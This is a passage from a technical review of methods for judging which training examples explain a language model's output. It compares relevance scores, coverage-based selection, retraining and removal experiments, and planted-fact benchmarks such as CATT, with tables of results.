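Near-copies would also make the other two methods' low scores harder to explain. A training example with almost the same gradient as the test instance has a gradient cosine close to 1, so a plain cosine ranking would put it at or near the top. Step 1 would then give it nearly all the weight, and the selection would score well whatever the other nine examples were. Yet LESS's top ten scored −22 dB. Either BM25's examples rebuild the gradient only in combination, or the gradients used for the LESS ranking differ in some important way from those used to score BM25's selections. Schoenegger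 and Roth leave the cause of the low scores to future work.

The appendix also combines the scores for selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples into totals, which appear to be areas under a curve from 1 to 25 examples. If so, a selection that scored 0 dB at every size would get a total of about 13.8 dB. Random selection's total of +10.95 dB is therefore below the baseline of all zeros, even though it is positive.

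### Choosing examples for coverage

To reduce repetition, Schoenegger and Roth choose examples by facility location, a method that takes its name from placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are candidate training examples, and the selected ones are the warehouses. The coverage of a selection is

*F* = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(*i*, *j*),

where *i* runs over the candidates and *j* over the selected examples. Each candidate counts only through its similarity to the closest selected example, so a second copy of an example adds nothing.

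The algorithm starts with the 100 top-ranked examples and repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

(Δ + 1)^λ / *c*^(1−λ).

Δ is the increase in coverage, and *c* is a penalty that is lower for more influential examples. At λ = 0 only influence counts, and at λ = 1 only coverage does.

For example, suppose the candidates are two near-copies, A and A′, and two other texts, B and C. The near-copies have a similarity of 1, B and C have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The algorithm has already picked A. Adding A′ would not increase coverage, but adding B would increase it by 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C. If A′ has a cost of 1.1 and B has a cost of 2, then at λ = 0.5 A′ scores 0.95 and B scores 1.14. The algorithm picks B, even though A′ is more influential.

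In a case study of one test instance, DataInf's top five included several examples with very similar prompts. The selection kept two of these at λ = 0.25, one at 0.5 and 0.75, and none at 1.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested two methods that reward diversity, AIDE and *DIVINE* (2021). DIVINE maximizes the total importance of the selected examples plus γ times their diversity. For each test instance, Schoenegger and Roth tried 20 values of γ and kept the one that gave the largest average distance between examples. They prefer coverage to diversity because an outlier raises diversity by being far from everything else but represents few other candidates.

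These are the scores in decibels for ten examples chosen from the most influential ones.

| Selection rule | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | +22.08 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | +23.77 |
| Facility location, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | +30.00 |
| Facility location, λ = 1 | −19.54 | −19.28 | +15.50 |

Facility location improved the gradient-based selections by about 2 to 3 dB but left them far below random selection. A shorter average gradient could produce this gain even if the selected examples were no more relevant. If ten gradients of length *L* have an average pairwise cosine of *c*, the squared length of their average is *L*²(1 + 9*c*)/10. Lowering *c* from 0.9 to 0.4 halves this squared length, which gives a gain of about 3 dB when length causes most of the error. If this explanation is right, DIVINE, whose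 settings maximize the distance between examples, should gain more than facility location. It did with DataInf, but with LESS it gained slightly less than facility location at λ = 1.

BM25's scores are already well above 0 dB, so its gain at λ = 0.5 must come from better reconstruction. Using coverage alone lowered BM25's score by almost 7 dB, so the selection still had to take influence (here, word overlap) into account.

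Mirzasoleiman and colleagues justify using facility location for coreset selection by proving that the total distance from each training gradient to its nearest selected gradient is an upper bound on the error in rebuilding the full gradient, and that maximizing coverage minimizes this bound. The proof does not justify using it for explanations. A selection that covers the top 100 examples well can rebuild their combined gradient, but this helps only if the combined gradient resembles that of the test instance.

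### Testing the score by fine-tuning

Schoenegger and Roth checked the score against what happens when the model trains on a selection. They trained the model for one more step on the selected examples and, separately, for one step on a random set of the same size. Prediction support is the difference in the log-probability of the original output:

log *p*(output after the selection) − log *p*(output after the random set).

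They also measured prediction shift, which compares how far the two steps moved the model's full set of predicted probabilities, in any direction.

To confirm that one step was enough to detect an effect, they trained on the test instance itself. In 98.5% of cases, this raised the probability of the output more than training on a random example did.

Across all selections, the relevance score had a rank correlation of 0.09 with prediction support and 0.07 with prediction shift. Among selections that scored above 0 dB, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.37. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a score above 0 dB is a useful sign that training on the selection will support the output. They expect no relationship below that point, because unrelated examples should not push the output in either direction.

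Gradient length also helps explain the weak overall correlation. A small, plain gradient step on a selection changes the output's log-probability roughly in proportion to *t* · *ḡ*, which is 0.85 for the close pair, 10 for the long pair and 0.005 for the tiny pair. The long pair would therefore raise the log-probability most, yet it has the lowest relevance score.

The correlation of 0.58 also depends on the ranking method used to choose the examples. The appendix gives separate correlations with prediction support for selections above 0 dB.

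| Model | BM25 | DataInf | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.48 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.53 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.53 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

All the positive correlations come from BM25. For DataInf and LESS, higher scores went with slightly to moderately lower support. The combined correlation is higher than any of the nine separate correlations, so part of it must come from differences between the groups. BM25's selections probably tend to have both higher scores and more support than the others, which would produce a correlation even if the score did not track support within a group.

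The validation therefore supports using the score to judge examples found by word overlap, but not to compare selections from gradient-based methods, which were the main reason for designing the score.

### Judging gradients by gradients

The score avoids using embedding similarity, which barely correlates with gradient-based rankings, to judge those rankings, but it has its own circularity. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes GradMatch, which picks examples one at a time to reduce the error in rebuilding a dataset's gradient. If a developer used the same procedure to rebuild a test gradient, the selection would score well by design, even if gradients were a poor guide to what the model had learned.

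A selection built this way might also fit noise. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) warns that refitting the weights after every pick often selects samples that cancel random fluctuations in the target gradient, instead of following its general direction. The risk is greater when explaining a model's output, because the target is the gradient of that single output.

DataInf and LESS both scored far below BM25, so circularity did not help them here. It matters more when judging what a good score can prove. Schoenegger and Roth accept that the examples BM25 selected may have had little or no influence during training, for example because of saturation.

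They also warn against using the score alone to evaluate faithfulness, since relevance doesn't guarantee it. The score can't show whether DataInf and LESS do poorly because their rankings are unfaithful or for some other reason.

Their experiments covered only models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the gradients covered only the parameters that LoRA added. However, according to *Follow the Gradient*, a method called LoRIF has scaled gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters by storing a compact version of each gradient. Random projection, which Schoenegger and Roth used to compress their gradients, may also lose useful information. In the paraphrase experiment by Hinterleitner and colleagues, a small selected subset of model components worked better than random projection.

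Schoenegger and Roth did not test whether people understand an output better when the selection has a higher score. They argue for less repetition because they assume a redundant example teaches a user little, which is plausible but needs evidence from users. DIVINE's researchers asked 20 people with computer science experience to compare its selections with the top examples from influence functions. All 20 found DIVINE's selections of five clothing images more diverse, and 80% did for selections of ten. These judgments don't show whether a more varied selection helps people work out why a model gave an answer.

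## Checking against retraining and planted answers

A ranking method predicts which training examples affected an output, and a developer can test that prediction by changing the training data and training again. This needs no labels or embeddings, but it needs extra training. Fine-tuning a small model on the selected examples alone takes relatively little compute. Planting invented facts takes a larger fine-tuning run, and removing a property from a whole corpus means pretraining a second model. The one-step fine-tuning that Schoenegger and Roth used to validate their score takes less compute than any of these, but it shows only what the finished model would learn from a text.

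### Training on the selection alone

In *IAEval*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) test whether the selected examples are enough to produce the prediction. They fine-tune a text classifier on only the top 100 examples and compare its prediction with that of a model trained on all the data. Their sufficiency score is the percentage of test instances on which the two models agree.

Their second measure, completeness, asks whether the rest of the training data would have led to the same prediction. It has three steps:

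1. Rank the training set for a test instance and cut the ranking into equal pieces. Take ten examples from the end of each piece, plus the top ten overall.
2. Fine-tune a separate model on each of these small sets, and record how often it agrees with the full model.
3. Find the point in the ranking where average agreement above it exceeds average agreement below it by the most. That difference is the score.

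A ranking scores 100 if there is full agreement down to some point and none after it. The table gives results for SST-2, a set of film reviews, and LCQMC, a set of Chinese question pairs that may or may not mean the same thing.

| Ranking method | SST-2, sufficiency | SST-2, completeness | LCQMC, sufficiency | LCQMC, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 98.6 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 75.0 |
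| Gradient cosine, last layer | 99.8 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 64.1 |
| Representer points | 99.0 | 69.5 | 65.0 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.0 | – | 47.4 | – |

Representer point selection multiplies an embedding dot product by a factor that grows with the training example's error. On LCQMC, the same few examples with large errors ranked high for almost every test instance. Gu and colleagues read 100 of them and found 26 wrong labels, compared with 5 in a random sample of 100.

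The random score on SST-2 is 28%, lower than the roughly 50% a coin toss between two classes would give, because of how Gu and colleagues chose their test instances. They dropped any instance that at least four of five models classified correctly after training on 100 random examples, leaving those that such models tend to get wrong.

The main pitfall is that labels alone can produce a high score. If all 100 selected reviews are positive, a model fine-tuned on them will probably answer "positive" to everything, and so match every "positive" prediction of the full model. Ranking all examples with the predicted label first, in random order, should therefore score close to 100 on both measures. Gu and colleagues did not compare their methods with random examples that have the predicted label, so it is unclear how much of the 98% or more comes from anything other than the labels.

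This check is also hard to apply to generated text. 100 documents are too few to train a chatbot from scratch, and a pretrained model fine-tuned on them still retains what it learned in pretraining.

### Removing the selection

To test whether the output depended on the top-ranked examples, the developer deletes them, retrains with the same settings and measures how much the loss on the original output rises. The baseline is the rise after deleting the same number of random examples. Park and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with TRAK.

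Berdoz and colleagues used retraining to test explanations of whole sentences that a model had written. They trained a small language model on 2 million tokens of literature and generated four test outputs. For each output, they deleted the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each of four methods ranked highest, then retrained from scratch. The loss rose most after deleting the passages chosen by their own method, DABGO, which trains the model briefly toward the output and, separately, away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. Testing four outputs with four methods and three deletion sizes required 48 training runs, which is probably why they used only four outputs.

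A user would often prefer to know the effect of a single document, but this is much harder to measure. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that the result depends heavily on randomness in retraining, such as the order of the data. Suppose that the loss on an output varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that deleting one document raises it by 0.001. A developer would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. If the effects of 100 such documents added up, deleting all of them would raise the loss by 0.1, and two runs with them and two without would be enough.

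Removing one document at a time also misses the influence of documents that duplicate one another, such as those containing the sentence about Parliament in the Canberra example. Deleting all the near-copies of that sentence together might have changed the answer.

### Removal with the predictions held steady

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examine why influence estimates match real retraining so badly in neural networks. They split the mismatch into five parts, three of which arise because retraining answers a different question:

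- Retraining usually starts from the original random parameters, while influence functions start from the finished model.
- Influence functions usually include damping, a term that makes the Hessian invertible. It also keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Most networks stop training before they reach an optimum, so further training changes them even if nobody removes an example.

The other two parts are real errors, one from using a linear approximation and one from inverting the Hessian inexactly. In most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the remaining parts.

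Bae and colleagues therefore propose a different standard for comparison, the proximal Bregman response function. Instead of retraining on the original labels, it starts from the trained parameters θˢ and looks for the parameters θ that minimize

(1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ(θ) − (1/*N*) *L*(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

*D*ᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example *i* has moved from the original model's prediction. For the usual loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so it is zero until the prediction changes. *L* is the loss on the removed example. It is subtracted, so minimizing the objective favors a higher loss on that example. The last term penalizes large parameter changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the *L* term, the original model would already be the best solution, so the result does not include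 the effect of training for longer.

They tested five networks on a tenth of MNIST, deleting a random training example each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence function's estimates and the effects of three kinds of removal.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Predictions held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
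| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Grosse and colleagues adopted this narrower target for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses it to define influence for neural networks.

The constrained version avoids most of the noise of retraining. A good result can show that an influence function correctly estimates how this particular model would shift if someone pushed it away from one example, but not that a model trained without the example would have behaved differently. Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't depend on exact retraining. That seems right for cleaning data, but whether the chatbot would still have said "Canberra" without a certain document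 is a question about real retraining.

### Planting errors in summaries

Retraining shows whether the selected examples mattered, but not which examples the ranking method should have found. A developer can know those examples in advance by planting them in the training data.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2023) ran an early test with planted errors in news summaries, in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*. They picked four pairs of places, such as England and China. When an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed the summary to say "China" about half the time. A model trained on this data began to make the same mistake in new summaries. The researchers then checked whether ranking methods could find the altered examples, which made up between 0.4% and 1.2% of the data for each pair.

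Their own method compares the wrong summary with a corrected one. For five wrong summaries, it trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected text and another on the wrong text. Each training example then gets the score

loss after training on the corrections − loss after training on the errors.

A high score means the example becomes harder to predict once the model stops making the mistake. Finally, a classifier learns to separate the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring and rescores the rest.

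This method had a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 for BM25, 0.04 for an embedding-based method and 0.03 for TracIn. Most of the improvement came from the contrast. For the pair London and Belfast, removing the contrast lowered the method's average precision from 0.96 to 0.18, and adding both the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised TracIn's from 0.02 to 0.87. TracIn had failed mainly because it selected examples that made the whole summary more likely, when only one word was wrong.

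Ladhak and colleagues also tried the method on real errors. A model trained on New York Times summaries named people absent from the article in 18% of its summaries. Retraining without the 50,000 examples their method ranked highest cut this to 5%, compared with 15% for BM25. The method needs someone to write the corrected output, which is easy for a wrong name but much harder for a reply with no single right version.

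### Planting facts that exist nowhere else

CATT, a benchmark released in October 2026 with *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, uses planting to find out why ranking methods fail. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it.

In the first task, the facts describe 50 functions, each of which returns one fixed answer whatever its input. The researchers added the function names and answers to the vocabulary as new tokens. Another language model wrote the documents as tutorials, test suites, cheat sheets and other formats. The test prompts have the form "The output of f(67) is", a phrase that appears in none of these documents.

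The second task has 50 rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. One rule might send luggage with a red strap to Birch and ignore whether it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document shows eight worked cases and states the rule. The test prompts use new words for the objects and new combinations of properties, so a model can't answer by recalling a case.

For each fact, the researchers varied the number of documents, *N*, up to 50. They also made a harder version of the function task by adding one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line that copies the test prompt's wording and ends in the same answer token as the function being tested, but names a different function. They measured recall@*N*, the share of a fact's *N* documents that appear in the top *N*. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

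TRAK's recall was about 0.9 with one document per function and below 0.1 with 50. Recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, the influence function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, and stayed below 0.35 for every other gradient-based method. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero even with one document per function. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

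Because each model trained for about 1,000 steps, adding documents also reduced how many times it trained on each one, from 200 with one document per function to four with 50. Some of TRAK's decline may therefore reflect weaker memorization of each document rather than repetition of the fact.

Similarity between last-token states did badly in every setting, although it scored almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' experiments. Their test instances shared a template with training examples of the same class, while CATT's prompts are designed to look different from the documents that answer them. The final token of a cheat sheet may also carry little information about which function the sheet describes. An embedding check based on these states would reject most of the documents from which the model learned its answer.

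BM25 did well throughout because a function's name appears in its own documents and almost nowhere else. The property words identify the documents for the sorting rules in the same way. The researchers list this as a limitation of the benchmark.

### Repairing the ranking method

The gradient-based methods failed partly because a document's score averages over all its tokens. Suppose a relevant document has 240 tokens. Ten of them state the answer and score 1 each, while the scores of the other 230 are noise that adds up to −8. The average is 2/240, or 0.008. An irrelevant document of the same length whose noise adds up to 6 averages 0.025 and ranks higher. If the score averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the relevant document would score at least 1 and rank higher unless the noise on individual tokens was just as large.

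This works only if the important tokens score highly. The gradient of the usual loss often prevents this, because its factor of 1 − *p* lowers the answer's score in documents the model has learned well. The researchers therefore used log-odds gradients, which lack that factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. For the gradient dot product on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function, recall changed as follows:

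| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all tasks and dataset sizes, the two changes together raised recall by between 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the gradient dot product. In one sorting document, switching from the usual loss to log-odds shifted the highest scores from the names of the objects to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document moved from rank 1,499 to rank 12 out of 1,500.

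Every result in the table comes from one model, trained once on one set of documents, so bad retrieval can be entirely due to the ranking method. A developer who saw only the top-left result might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't rely on documents that state the answer, or that gradients contain no useful information about those documents.

Some of the gain probably comes from matching the answer. In the function task, each answer token belongs to one function, so without distractors a search for that token would find exactly the right documents. Distractors also contain the token, but only once, while the real documents repeat it in tables and code. Averaging over the top ten tokens gives higher scores to documents with that repetition. This shortcut doesn't work for the sorting rules, because every document mentions both queues. There were still gains on that task, but recall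 remained lower.

Outside the benchmark, the log-odds change helped more consistently than the token selection. On FTRACE-TREx, deleting the examples chosen by EK-FAC and retraining lowered accuracy by 30% with the standard method and by 46% with both changes. For the gradient dot product, the drop grew from 7% to 23%. But once a method used log-odds, counting only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points and sometimes made it worse. The best number of tokens also differs between tasks, and a developer without planted facts has no obvious way to choose it.

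A more general problem with planting is that other documents can still affect the output, even though the source of the fact is known. In the retrained models that the researchers inspected, every mistake on the function task was to name a function where an answer belonged. CATT counts all documents about other functions as irrelevant, but they could help prevent this mistake by teaching the model what kind of token comes next. The distractors among them show this in exactly the format of the test prompt.

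Planting the facts also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, from 50% to between 20% and 34%. A method that works on these damaged models may not work as well on an ordinary chatbot.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Planted documents are artificial. Sindlinger and colleagues instead start with ordinary text and take something out of it, as in their experiment with facts. The general check has three steps:

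1. Divide the corpus into sentences that have a certain property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the sentences that have the property. Keep only the test instances that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences for those test instances, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The second step confirms that the property came from the removed sentences, which is an untested assumption in a plain label check. It also requires a lot of compute, since every property needs its own pretrained model. The researchers limited the compute by using small models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

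Besides facts, they studied four grammatical phenomena. Each test instance is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one, a contrast like the one Ladhak and colleagues used. The last column gives the best result for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

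| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | Up to 30% |

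For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Among the four phenomena, removing the sentences usually lowered accuracy to chance or below, so the model depended on them. The exception was quantifiers after "there", where accuracy stayed above chance, possibly because the filter missed some sentences.

Many of the other influential sentences were less directly related to the phenomenon. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself" because it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. For words like "anymore", some influential sentences contained only a negation. Sindlinger and colleagues found these partial matches by looking through the results and then searching for the patterns automatically. But negation is common in English, so such a match is weak evidence unless negation appears more often in the influential sentences than in random ones.

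The results for facts were similar. Many of the top ten sentences named only one of a fact's two entities, and between 4% and 9% expressed the same relation with a different answer, such as another country's capital.

BM25 found reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, far more often than any influence function. With the contrast, BM25 only has to find sentences that contain "himself" rather than "herself", and all of those contain a reflexive pronoun. A method with no access to the model can therefore get a perfect score on this test. The influence function approximation with no correction for curvature was consistently the weakest of the three, so some of the low scores must be due to the ranking methods.

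Removing text can also have side effects. After the sentences supporting the facts were removed, the model trained on Wikipedia lost 261 of the facts it had known. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 100 facts, so it must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting mentions of Warsaw made Prague a stronger candidate for the capital of the Czech Republic. So an answer may change for reasons that have little to do with the sentences that state it.

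### Removing everything except the property

Sindlinger and colleagues show that influential sentences often lack the property, but they did not remove those sentences to see whether they mattered. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this removal test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studying 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

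For each phenomenon, they first ranked the sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences. If *m* is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, the quantity they traced is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))).

This measure is large when the model prefers the wrong sentence and close to zero when it strongly prefers the right one. Unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly with the parameters, so it has a useful gradient. They normalized the influence scores as RelatIF does.

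They then set aside every sentence that a hand-written filter flagged as containing the phenomenon. They deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch. As a baseline, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. Each retrained model had the same initial parameters as the original and saw the remaining data in the same order, which removed much of the noise that makes the effects of single deletions hard to measure.

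Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models tested. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The damage was also specific to the phenomenon, since deleting the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but deleting those chosen for a different one lowered it by only 0.3.

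A label check would have rejected all 60,000 sentences, since the researchers chose them because they lacked the phenomenon. Yet deleting them clearly hurt the model. For the five phenomena with enough examples to compare, it hurt more than deleting 60,000 sentences that did contain the phenomenon. Direct examples may still be useful, since others remained in the corpus and the deleted ones were a random sample rather than the most influential.

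Word overlap was not a good guide to influence either. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 60,000 sentences that BM25 rated most similar to the test sentences, accuracy fell less than when they deleted the influential ones. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the tests than random sentences did, but they shared part of the grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the random rate across the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure it. For example, one test, about patients selling a couch, concerned a reflexive pronoun after a subject with a relative clause inside it. An influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause. An encoder that responds to topic would rate the two as dissimilar.

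There are reasons for some caution about the size of the effect. Accuracy fell most for phenomena that the original models had barely learned, where a small push could change many answers. The test sentences also came from the same templates as the sentences used to calculate influence, so part of the drop may come from the templates rather than the grammar. Nobody checked a sample of the 60,000 by hand for direct examples that the filters had missed, although Dai and colleagues expect few because the filters tend to remove too much.

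The experiment took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, but it tested only large groups, so any single sentence among the 60,000 might have had no effect. If a developer picked five of them to explain one output, this result would make it more plausible that they mattered, but confirming it would mean going back to small deletions, which give noisy results.
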